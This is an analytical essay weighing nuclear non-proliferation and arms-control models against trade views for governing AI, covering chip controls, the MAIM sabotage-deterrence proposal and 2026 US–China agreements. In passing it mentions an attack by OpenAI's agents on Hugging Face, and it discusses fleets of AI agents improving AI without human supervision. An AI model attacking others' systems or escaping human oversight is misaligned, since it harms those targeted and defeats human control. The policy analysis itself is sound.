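Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear non-proliferation regime as essentially an export cartel. The regime is the system of treaties, inspections and trade rules that limits who can build a bomb. A cartel works only if its members control something that outsiders need and cannot get elsewhere, which for the bomb is enriched uranium or plutonium. They think AI has no equivalent. If they are right, the case for restricting AI's spread is much weaker.

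Horowitz and Kahn call these materials finite and geographically concentrated, which is slightly misleading. Uranium ore is fairly common. The hard part is separating uranium-235 from the far more plentiful uranium-238, which behaves almost identically in chemical reactions and is only about 1% heavier. An enrichment plant turns the uranium into a gas and spins it through thousands of centrifuges, each of which raises the concentration of uranium-235 a little. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so a country has to make it in a reactor and then extract it from the spent fuel. Bomb material is therefore a manufactured product, and governments mostly withhold the plants, parts and know-how needed to make it. In this respect it is more like a chip than Horowitz and Kahn allow.

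Enriched uranium is easier to make than the nuclear comparison implies. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) studied centrifuge programmes in twenty countries and concluded that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. He says in an MIT News *3 Questions* interview that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Most of the countries that developed centrifuges stopped short of building a bomb. Kemp thinks they valued their ties with the United States and others more, and were satisfied to know that they could build one if they had to.

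Nuclear weapons spread more slowly than officials feared. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* reports that Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary in the 1960s, expected that eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973. Only China and, by most accounts, Israel had acquired them by then.

Nuclear weapons spread slowly even though the controls on them leaked, so reports of smuggled chips do not prove that chip controls are pointless. But if Kemp is right, the nuclear controls had a great deal of help from governments that decided they did not want the bomb. It would be much harder to make chip controls work, because hardly any government has decided that it does not want AI, and the controls would go against the wishes of almost everyone they apply to.

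### From the lithography machine to the data centre

Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips but does not make them. It sends its designs to factories, mainly those of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which dominates the production of the most advanced chips. TSMC builds each chip in layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a sensitive coating, and other machines then etch the pattern into the material beneath. The finished processor goes into a package with stacks of fast memory, which come mainly from two South Korean companies and one American one.

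The smallest chip patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML has sold machines that use it. Low, Turner and Dean (2026) report in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* that ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers and that each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components. The previous generation of machines uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a much longer wavelength. A factory can still make quite advanced chips with the best of these, called immersion machines, by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure takes time and adds another chance of error.

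*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that compute is the easiest ingredient of AI to regulate, because officials can count chips and deny people access to them, they can find large data centres, and very few companies make the equipment. Belfield, one of its co-authors, argues that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in making AI chips have between one and three, all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

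The figures compare chips with the parts and tools that go into a nuclear programme, some of which are ordinary industrial goods, and not with enriched uranium itself, which also has very few producers. Still, they rebut the claim that AI lacks any input that a small group of countries could withhold. Even *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (Leung, Fischer and Dafoe, 2019), which called export controls a poor tool for modern dual-use technologies, made an exception for the equipment and expertise needed to design and produce AI processors.

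Belfield adds that the best chips are hard to stockpile because each generation quickly goes out of date. A centrifuge from 1990 can still enrich uranium for a bomb, but a developer who stops buying new chips soon falls behind the frontier. Chip suppliers therefore keep some leverage over past customers.

Sastry and colleagues point out that a chip is more like a centrifuge and a data centre more like an enrichment plant, so Patel chose the wrong part of the process when he told Huang that compute is like enriched uranium. Chips process data, and the finished model is the equivalent of the enriched uranium. But unlike uranium, a model can be copied, which weakens the comparison.

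### How long can the suppliers hold out?

Horowitz and Kahn reply that the chip industry's concentration is temporary and that slightly less advanced expertise is already spreading fast.

One pressure comes from Chinese efforts to copy the machines. In June 2026, Low and colleagues used ASML's history to suggest starting points for forecasting when China will produce its own machines on a commercial scale: the late 2030s for EUV and the mid-2030s for immersion DUV. In July, *China reportedly starts making homegrown DUV chipmaking tools* (Chen, 2026) reported that China had begun to manufacture its own immersion machines. Starting to manufacture a machine is a long way from making it reliably in large numbers, so the forecast may still hold, but the news makes the mid-2030s look a bit late. Analysts quoted in *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) did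 not think ASML's dominance was at risk unless the American government intervened. In October, China was also claiming a breakthrough in EUV, though *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) judged that it still had far to go.

"Temporary" could therefore mean ten years or more for the most difficult machine, much longer than the "few critical years" that worried Patel. But China can make AI chips without EUV, and needs it only to make the best ones cheaply and in quantity. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) describes a limit to how far China's chipmakers can go with older equipment and new approaches.

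Better algorithms are the other great pressure. Suppose that they cut the compute needed for a certain capability by a factor of g every year, and that a country under export controls has only 1/m of the compute the leader used to reach it. If the country's supply stays the same and it learns the new methods as they appear, it will reach that capability after

t = ln m / ln g

years. With a tenth of the leader's compute (m = 10) and requirements that fall threefold each year (g = 3), the delay is 2.1 years. Cutting the country's supply to a hundredth only doubles the delay, to 4.2 years. If requirements fall tenfold each year, a tenth of the compute means a delay of just one year. These are illustrative numbers, but they show why tighter controls bring diminishing returns, and why the speed of algorithmic progress matters so much. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis,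 discussed a real case with Dwarkesh Patel in 2026: China gets less than 10% of new compute, but its labs also need less.

The formula gives the time a rival needs to reach a fixed capability, but the leader will have advanced further by then. A control can therefore keep a rival behind the leader even if it doesn't stop the rival from gaining a dangerous capability.

Horowitz and Kahn also say developers might stop needing so many chips if building ever larger models is no longer worthwhile. Belfield concedes that his proposals would lose much of their motivation if larger training runs stopped bringing better results, if algorithms improved enough, or if developers learned to spread a training run over many separate sites.

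The two camps hardly disagree about the basic mechanism, which is delay. Horowitz and Kahn write that export controls give a country time before its competitors catch up, and that the policy question is how to use it. Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on compute may have more effect on when and to whom a capability becomes available than on whether it does. They want society to use the delay to prepare defences. A delay can be valuable if it is used, for example, to fix software before attackers get a model that can find the flaws, but it is worth much less if the government that imposed it has no plan for the time.

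### Does AI have a threshold?

Horowitz and Kahn describe the value of nuclear weapons as binary: "you either have them or you don't". Even an old and crude bomb changes how other states treat its owner. They cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a sign of how much this threshold matters. AI has no comparable threshold that states use force to keep others from crossing. It is more like engines or aircraft carriers, where performance and numbers count.

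A second difference is that AI's advantages do not plateau, which Klyman and Piliero list among the features unique to AI. Once a state can destroy an enemy's cities even after being attacked, additional warheads gain it little, and a state with a small arsenal can deter one with a much larger arsenal. By contrast, an AI model that searches for weaknesses in software is worth less if the defender has a better model.

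Horowitz and Kahn treat the fact that AI's value rises gradually with capability as a reason to drop the non-proliferation framework. It is a good reason to drop the goal of keeping every new country from crossing a threshold, since AI has no threshold comparable to getting a bomb. But it strengthens the case for controls that only slow a rival down, because a country with poor chips has worse AI for as long as the shortage lasts. Poor centrifuges, by comparison, still produce a bomb eventually, and that bomb can do most of what a better one could.

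They would answer that worse AI may be good enough. If open-weight models slightly behind the frontier can handle most business uses, most crime and most core military functions, including intelligence, logistics and autonomous systems, they argue, states will have far less reason to collect restricted chips. This is plausible for logistics, where a slightly better model saves a little more fuel, but much less plausible for codebreaking, where the second-best model may find nothing.

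Codebreaking also shows how a threshold could appear even though AI improves smoothly. A cipher is either secure or broken, so a small gain in mathematical ability could suddenly expose a great deal of secret communication. Horowitz and Kahn say that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might give its creator a lasting advantage and so have binary value after all, though they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven. The most likely route to superintelligence would be a model that could build its successors without people.

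If there is such a threshold, nobody knows where it is. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. Their figure was far too low, but others could check and correct it because it was a physical quantity. No one can make a comparable estimate for superintelligence. A government that wanted to keep rivals below the threshold would have to guess, and would probably restrict too little or far too much.

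### Signals, copies and owners

The United States learned of the first Soviet bomb because an aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the test. Seismographs could later detect underground explosions from other continents. A new AI model gives off no such signal, and American officials learned of the cryptographic weaknesses described earlier because Anthropic and OpenAI told them.

Chips are also harder to track than uranium. Sastry and colleagues note that they are not radioactive, so they do not set off detectors at ports. Large data centres are easier to detect. Belfield expected the biggest training runs of 2030 to need about five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people, and a site like that would be hard to miss in satellite images. But the images would not show whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

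AI differs most from nuclear technology in how easily it can be copied. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Plans for a bomb have leaked before, but they have rarely been enough, because the thief still had to produce the uranium or plutonium. Stolen weights already contain the result of the expensive training. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) identifies how fast AI spreads as the key difference from nuclear technology. Klyman and Piliero add that many models one generation behind the frontier are free to download.

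The trade view is clearly right that export controls can't work on published models, because no control can recall a file once it has been released. For models that are still secret, Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments should insist on strong security before the weights get out. Stealing a model also adds less to military power if the thief lacks the chips to run it.

Private ownership of AI makes all of this harder. Governments built the first bombs and have guarded them closely ever since, as McNamara says, whereas the American armed forces now depend heavily on civilian innovation. In 2023, according to Klyman and Piliero, companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models and governments produced two. Companies want as many customers as possible. The technology analyst Ben Thompson has argued that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons, the United States would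 have destroyed the company. Patel replies that neither private firms nor the Pentagon would be an ideal guardian of superintelligence.

The chip suppliers are private companies as well, and the most important of them are foreign. TechNews' *中方手上真的有 EUV？* (2026) reported in June that the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had raised concerns with ASML's executives in a series of meetings that EUV machines might have reached China. ASML strongly denied it. The American government was still asking a Dutch company for the location of the most closely guarded equipment in the supply chain.

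## Would nuclear-style deterrence and arms control work for AI?

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, until the Soviet Union built its own bomb. By the late 1960s each country could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, because it had a large arsenal and kept some of it on submarines that the other could not find. Starting a nuclear war would have been suicidal for either side, a situation strategists call mutual assured destruction. It prevents war only while both sides stay vulnerable, because a country with good enough missile defences might think it could attack and survive the retaliation. The two governments therefore agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 to build almost no defences against each other's missiles.

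### A threat to disable the rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a similar standoff for AI, called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would allow a rival to build superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of it and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states would therefore disable the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected this would have little reason to try.

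The threatened responses escalate from spying to covert interference, open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centres, though Hendrycks and his co-authors think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They believe the great powers are already in this standoff, because large data centres are hard to protect and building them underground can take three to five times as long. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to tell each other what they would respond to and to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile shields. They also want inspections, so that nobody attacks a site that is only running chatbots. The standoff would be temporary, giving states some years to find ways of checking each other's promises.

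Hendrycks and colleagues take the nuclear comparison seriously, but they reject the most obvious policy to draw from it, a government-run "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. They argue that China could watch such a project from space and would not simply wait for the result. So the strategic-weapon view does not by itself imply that a state should race for a monopoly.

Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it can do harm. A closer precedent is the preventive attack on a nuclear programme. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) recounts how American officials considered destroying China's nuclear facilities in 1963 and 1964. President Kennedy had an envoy raise the subject in Moscow, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided they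 would rather let China test a bomb than attack it unprovoked, and China tested one a month later.

Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret weapons programme.

### When would a government carry out the threat?

Suppose that a rival's project, left alone, has a probability p of bringing it dominance, and that this would cost another state a loss of L. If the other state does nothing, it expects to lose p × L. If it attempts sabotage, which succeeds with probability s, it still expects to lose (1 − s) × p × L, and it also pays C, the expected cost of the escalation that may follow. Sabotage is worthwhile, and the threat of it credible, when

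s × p × L > C

Let L be 100 and C be 20. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern is plausible. As the project advances, p rises because success is closer, and s falls because the developer has more finished work to copy and hide.

| Stage of the project | s | p | s × p × L | Is sabotage worth a cost of 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.8 | 0.2 | 16 | No |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.5 | 30 | Yes |
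| Late | 0.2 | 0.9 | 18 | No |

Sabotage makes sense only in the middle stage, and a government has to recognise that stage from outside. If its intelligence service puts p at 0.3, the government could attack too soon or wait too long. If the project is really at the early stage, the government calculates that sabotage would avoid an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.3 × 100 = 24. It attacks, accepting a loss of 20 to avoid a true expected loss of 16. If the project is at the middle stage, the government calculates 0.6 × 0.3 × 100 = 18, which is less than 20, and waits. By the time it has better information, the project may have reached the late stage, when dominance is likely and sabotage is no longer worth attempting.

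Fear of being attacked makes the problem worse. A government that sees an even chance of escalation whatever it does should attribute only half of C to its own attack. That reduces C to 10, and an attack at the early stage now looks worthwhile. If its rival reasons the same way, each has a motive to attack first.

The value of s also depends on what counts as success. An attack that sets a project back by six months has not prevented dominance, and it may drive the work into hiding, as happened in Iraq. If only attacks that stop a project for good count, s would be much smaller than the vulnerability of data centres suggests.

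Johnson's advisers faced a simpler choice in 1964. A few Chinese bombs would not have let China dominate the United States, so p was close to zero, and attacking could have started a war.

### Can anyone see the project in time?

The most detailed criticism of MAIM concerns p. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it is close to superintelligence, when it is really preparing a national cloud-computing service. American spies could also miss a new model design that matters far more than the chips, because satellites and trade records reveal hardware but may show no trace of a better algorithm. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released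 its R1 model in January 2025, having built it for much less than American frontier models cost.

The cryptographic discoveries of 2026 support Arnold's argument, since Beijing would have had to spy to learn of them before Washington announced them. Arnold adds that spying to monitor a project is hard to distinguish from spying to steal it. This creates a conflict within the MAIM proposal, which also calls for AI companies to guard their model weights against terrorists, because security against theft makes a laboratory harder for a foreign government to monitor.

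Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, his colleague at the Center for AI Safety, reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that MAIM does not create the danger, but that doesn't show that MAIM reduces it. Inspection, which they recommend, would reduce it, but a government needs its rival's consent to inspect.

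Critics also say that MAIM has no clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja draw one at the far end of recursive self-improvement, where a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI with full autonomy. David Abecassis objected that the step from there to superintelligence might take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years.

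Even with years to respond, a foreign government would struggle to tell when a developer had crossed the line. A laboratory where ten people supervise 10,000 AI agents would be on the permitted side. If the agents carried on without those people, the laboratory would have crossed the line, but its data centre would look the same from outside. AI already writes most of the code at the big AI companies, so the government would be trying to detect the end of a gradual change.

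Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can work without a precise line. They point out that American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and that nobody has taken down the American power grid, even though the exact threshold is unclear. But a blackout is obvious to everyone, including the attacker, and a vague line is much easier to tolerate when both sides can see how close they are to it.

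### Would the threat deter anyone?

Probably the most damaging criticism comes from Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the government. They argue that even a credible threat may fail, because a state loses its AI programme whether it gives it up or is attacked, so giving it up has "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack".

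Suppose a government values dominance in AI at 100, its rivals' sabotage would succeed four times out of five, and successful sabotage would leave it with a loss of 10 in wasted spending. Going ahead is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = 12 on average, while stopping is worth nothing. The government will therefore go ahead, even though it fully expects its rivals to carry out their threat. The threatened loss is much larger in nuclear deterrence, where an attacker could expect to lose its cities.

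Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if the rival doesn't stop. The rival would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow it down, and threats aimed at the most dangerous methods might push it towards safer ones. A state that refused all inspections and carried on would also reveal its intentions. They doubt that any government would persist against this much resistance. These are reasonable points, but they describe a policy that slows a rival. That is also the main effect of export controls, which carry a much lower risk of war.

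The RAND authors also call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, since a state that seeks total dominance is the one coercing others. Their answer depends on everyone agreeing on what the AI project under threat is for. The data centre would probably belong to a private company that sells AI to millions of customers, and the company's government would call an attack on it an act of war.

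MAIM also may not survive a single mistake. Arnold describes the result of missing a rival's decisive advance as "Game over". Nuclear deterrence couldn't survive a failure either, but the government that started the war would have perished with its victims, whereas under MAIM a state that successfully hides its project wins. If there were a 10% chance each year of such a project going unnoticed, the chance of missing at least one in five years would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

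Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that MAIM lacks features that made nuclear deterrence work, such as reliable retaliation and certainty about who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can stop a project without either, and that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of mutual assured destruction. That is fair, but it also means the decades without nuclear war are not evidence that MAIM would work.

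The best argument for the proposal is that governments will consider sabotage if a rival's AI frightens them enough, whether or not the policy has a name, so they should discuss it beforehand. Its most useful measures are inspections of data centres and talks about red lines. Both are forms of arms control that Washington and Beijing would have to negotiate.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Negotiations began modestly in 2026. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, he and Donald Trump set up a regular dialogue on AI "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed on "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In these agreements, SI ("super intelligence") means AI. Trump prefers the term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence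 sound fake.

Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the fact sheet does not define "incident". Before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. It is unclear whether the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face would have counted. Stan also quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, who warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

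The Chinese government described the talks differently. Xi says in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other" and that "AI must be kept under human control". Foreign minister Wang Yi told reporters that the leaders had agreed to make good use of their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse. His briefing, as reported in Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), did not mention the incident channel, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced it.

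The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced further limits on China's access to AI chips. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He still opposed global AI rules, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the same day.

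The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made the more specific claim the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he said the agreement was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is much narrower, because it would allow an AI system to choose targets on its own once a person had approved the operation.

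The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It mentions neither guardrails nor a military agreement. Xi's statement is compatible with what Bessent said, but it expresses what Xi wants and does not commit China to anything specific.

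Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the military understanding will work. Checking compliance would be very difficult, because an officer who approves an AI's recommendation after two seconds counts as "involved", and a foreign government can't know how long he took. Xi and President Biden set a narrower precedent in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

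### Safety talks and tariffs

At both summits the leaders discussed AI alongside trade. In September they backed lower tariffs on $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction, and China planned to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal a year in 2027 and 2028. In Shenzhen, Trump asked Xi to do more for American farmers. The two countries' tariff truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent did not make clear what the leaders had agreed on trade, and a meeting in Miami in mid-December may settle the tariff cuts and the future of the truce.

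Talks on AI safety can be sincere even when they share a summit with talks on tariffs. Within five months of signing the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union concluded a large grain deal and a trade agreement. The trade agreement collapsed in January 1975, when the Soviet Union refused the conditions Congress had attached, but the ABM Treaty remained in force until 2002. The treaty had precise terms, and each side could see that it gained from them whatever happened to trade. The AI agreements have no such terms yet, so a dispute over soya beans or chips could end them more easily.

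### Beijing's answer to Amodei

Less than two weeks before Xi arrived in Washington, Amodei published his proposal to pace AI development, which included both a future agreement with China and stricter chip controls. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry took the proposal as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony in AI".

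*Global Times*, a newspaper that the Chinese Communist Party controls, interviewed three researchers who developed the complaint. Xiang Ligang said that Amodei admits he will need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan objected to the strategic-weapon view itself. If people believe that AI will decide a nation's safety and even civilisation's future, he argued, they will see the companies that make it as "strategic infrastructure" instead of ordinary businesses.

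Wang Yi made a more diplomatic version of the argument after the September summit, when he defined fairness between China and the United States as rejecting zero-sum games and "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". China has far less compute, so it would benefit most from this principle if the United States stopped trying to stay ahead.

A country can cooperate with a rival while denying it technology, as Western governments did by restricting exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc throughout the years of arms control. But Xiang does identify an obstacle, because the side that is behind has a reason to refuse a freeze. In January 1964 President Johnson proposed a freeze on the number of long-range nuclear missiles and bombers, and the Soviet Union, which had far fewer of them, refused. Serious negotiations began only in 1969, when it had nearly caught up. A China that is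 behind in compute has the same reason to refuse, and that reason becomes stronger the better American chip controls work.

### Why counting and capping suits missiles better

The Soviet-American agreements of 1972 also froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. Each side could count the other's silos from satellites. Missiles take years to build. They also have only one purpose, so limiting them does not harm the civilian economy.

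Even so, counting worked only partly, because the freeze limited launchers but not warheads. The United States had begun to deploy missiles with several warheads each in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s. Both arsenals kept growing while the number of launchers stayed fixed.

Better technology would undermine a limit on AI much faster than a limit on nuclear weapons. Suppose two governments agreed that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and that the computing needed for a given capability fell threefold each year. After three years, a developer could stay within the limit and produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations when the governments signed. The governments would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year to keep its effect constant, and each cut would need a new negotiation. A limit on the number of chips would have the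 same weakness, and unlike a limit on missiles, it would also hold back civilian users.

Inspecting a data centre might also reveal the developer's secrets or its customers' data, whereas counting the missiles in a silo reveals little about how to build them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using an AI inspector that reports only whether the site is keeping to the rules. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja described research on such methods as early but promising. Arnold objects that the tools may arrive only after AI has passed the point at which inspections matter.

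Governments may find it easier to agree on how to behave in a crisis than on how much AI each may have. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. The hotline did not limit weapons, and neither side had to reveal secrets to use it. The two governments took almost nine more years to agree on limits for their long-range missiles. The AI incident channel is the same kind of agreement as the hotline.

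## Why might AI be better handled as an export good?

If governments can barely limit AI or see what a rival is building, a country might do better to become the supplier others rely on. Supporters of the trade view expect this to work for four reasons. Sales pay for research, and programmers who learn one company's tools tend to keep using them. A supplier with many users also has a lot of influence over technical standards. Finally, refusing to sell leaves a rival's firms with a market free of competition.

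The best-known advocates of treating AI as an export good are Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips, and three members of the Trump administration. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, is a venture capitalist. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he had kept stakes in at least 449 companies with ties to AI, and his spokeswoman denied any conflict of interest. Sriram Krishnan was a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz before he joined the White House, and Michael Kratsios was an executive at Scale AI, which prepares data for AI developers.

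President Trump tends to treat Nvidia's interests as the country's. After Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026, Trump said that reinstating him would be best "for the Company, and also, for the U.S.A.", and the board did so the next day (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Much of the case for the trade view depends on whether the two interests coincide.

### Does selling abroad pay for research?

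Designing a new chip costs billions of dollars, but making each additional copy costs a few thousand, so every extra sale helps pay for the next design. In the financial year ending in January 2025, Nvidia spent $12.9 billion on research and development, about 10% of its $130.5 billion in revenue. At that rate, the $50 billion Chinese market Huang describes would support about $5 billion of research a year. Huang usually makes a broader claim, as when he told CNBC in May 2025 that sales to China would bring revenue, taxes and jobs back to the United States.

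But Nvidia already has plenty of money for research. In the same financial year it spent about $34 billion buying back its own shares, more than two and a half times its research budget. Demand for its chips also exceeds supply. AI Frontiers points out that American AI companies have faced shortages and compete with foreign buyers for chips. While the shortage lasts, each chip sold to China leaves one fewer for American buyers, and the foreign sale adds little to Nvidia's revenue. The argument would be stronger for a company with too few orders, or if chips became plentiful.

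### Why programmers stay with Nvidia

A graphics processor does thousands of small calculations at once, whereas an ordinary program works through its instructions more or less one by one. CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007, lets programmers use these chips for work other than graphics. A programmer writes a short function called a kernel, and CUDA runs copies of it across the whole chip. Nvidia also provides libraries of ready-made kernels for the operations AI needs most, such as multiplying large tables of numbers, and tunes them for each new generation of hardware. Nvidia designed CUDA to run only on its own chips.

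Most AI developers use a free toolkit such as PyTorch, which calls Nvidia's libraries, instead of writing kernels themselves. PyTorch can also call other chipmakers' libraries, so in theory a developer can change chips by editing a few lines of code. But some operations may be missing or slow on the new chip, and a training run across thousands of processors fails in ways engineers have not seen before. According to AI Frontiers, the immature software for Chinese chips makes training on them significantly slower and more expensive.

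This dependence is called lock-in, and a rough calculation shows whom it holds. Suppose that a rival chip does the same work for a fraction d less money, that a developer spends B on chips each year, and that moving to the new chip costs a one-off sum S. Over T years, moving pays if

d × B × T > S

Suppose a developer can save 10% of its chip spending for three years by moving to other chips, and the move costs $50 million. A start-up that spends $10 million a year on chips would save $3 million, less than the cost of moving, so it would stay. A company that spends $5 billion a year would save $1.5 billion, so it would move. These numbers are invented, but the pattern fits what the largest developers do. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designed itself, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia.

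Lock-in is therefore weakest for the customers who matter most to the balance of power. It may also be weakening for everyone, because AI that writes code well should reduce the cost of rewriting software for another chip. And much of what looks like lock-in in China may only be a preference for a better product, which will disappear once a local chip catches up. If the Chinese chip is worse value, d is negative and the developer stays with Nvidia even if switching costs nothing. Huang made the same point to Patel.

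Governments can also override the calculation, as Beijing and Washington have both done with the H200. A developer that might lose its chip supply next year has a reason to switch now, even if switching is costly and the new chip is worse.

### American standards

A technical standard is an agreed way of doing something, such as the shape of a plug. A company whose design becomes the standard has to change its products the least, and it may collect royalties from everyone else. The American government hopes to spread more than its technical standards. William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, said in an International Trade Administration announcement that he wanted the world's AI infrastructure to be "built on American technology, standards, and values". Kratsios has argued that the United States lost 5G telephone network sales to Huawei because it could not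 put together a package that other countries could buy.

Many of the standards that matter in AI arise through imitation rather than a committee. OpenAI publishes a format in which other companies' programs send requests to its models. So many programs use the format that competitors have adopted it, including China's DeepSeek. As the trade view predicts, an American company has set a standard that Chinese companies follow. But the shared standard also makes it easier to leave OpenAI, because customers can switch to DeepSeek by changing little more than an address and a password in their software.

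There may be more to gain from testing standards. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, suggests that export packages include tools the buyer's government can use to evaluate AI models itself. A country that adopted American tests might keep using them even if it later bought some of its models elsewhere.

### A protected market for Chinese chips

In 2025, Sacks defended sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, to China, arguing that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, which makes its own AI chips. He has also warned that China is exporting Huawei chips with DeepSeek models to poorer countries, and that the United States could "forfeit this technology race in large parts of the world".

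On the trade view, American policy that keeps Nvidia out of China helps Huawei become a competitor. A chip factory wastes fewer chips as it gains experience, and a supplier's software improves as customers find faults and complain until they are fixed. If Nvidia is absent, Chinese customers have to buy from Huawei and report its faults, however much they dislike its products at first. Huawei uses the income to improve, and in a few years its products are good enough to sell in Brazil or Indonesia.

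This can happen only if Huawei is short of customers. AI Frontiers reports that at the end of 2025 Huawei was not yet exporting any AI processors because it could not meet demand at home. A company that already sells everything it makes gains nothing this year from losing a competitor. It may gain later, because investors are more willing to fund a new factory if they expect a guaranteed market. Sacks's argument is therefore fairly weak over two years but considerably stronger over ten.

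### Ding's history of great powers

The best historical support for treating AI as a general-purpose technology comes from Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding argues that a country gains most when a general-purpose technology spreads through the rest of its economy, not, as the usual account holds, when it invents new technologies first and dominates the industries they create. This spread takes decades, and the country that does best is the one that trains enough ordinary engineers to put the technology to work.

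One of Ding's cases is the race between Britain, Germany and the United States in the late nineteenth century. The United States became the leading economy, although the usual account would have predicted Germany. German scientists were excellent, and German firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes, the high technology of the day. Ding attributes much of the American success to machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal parts.

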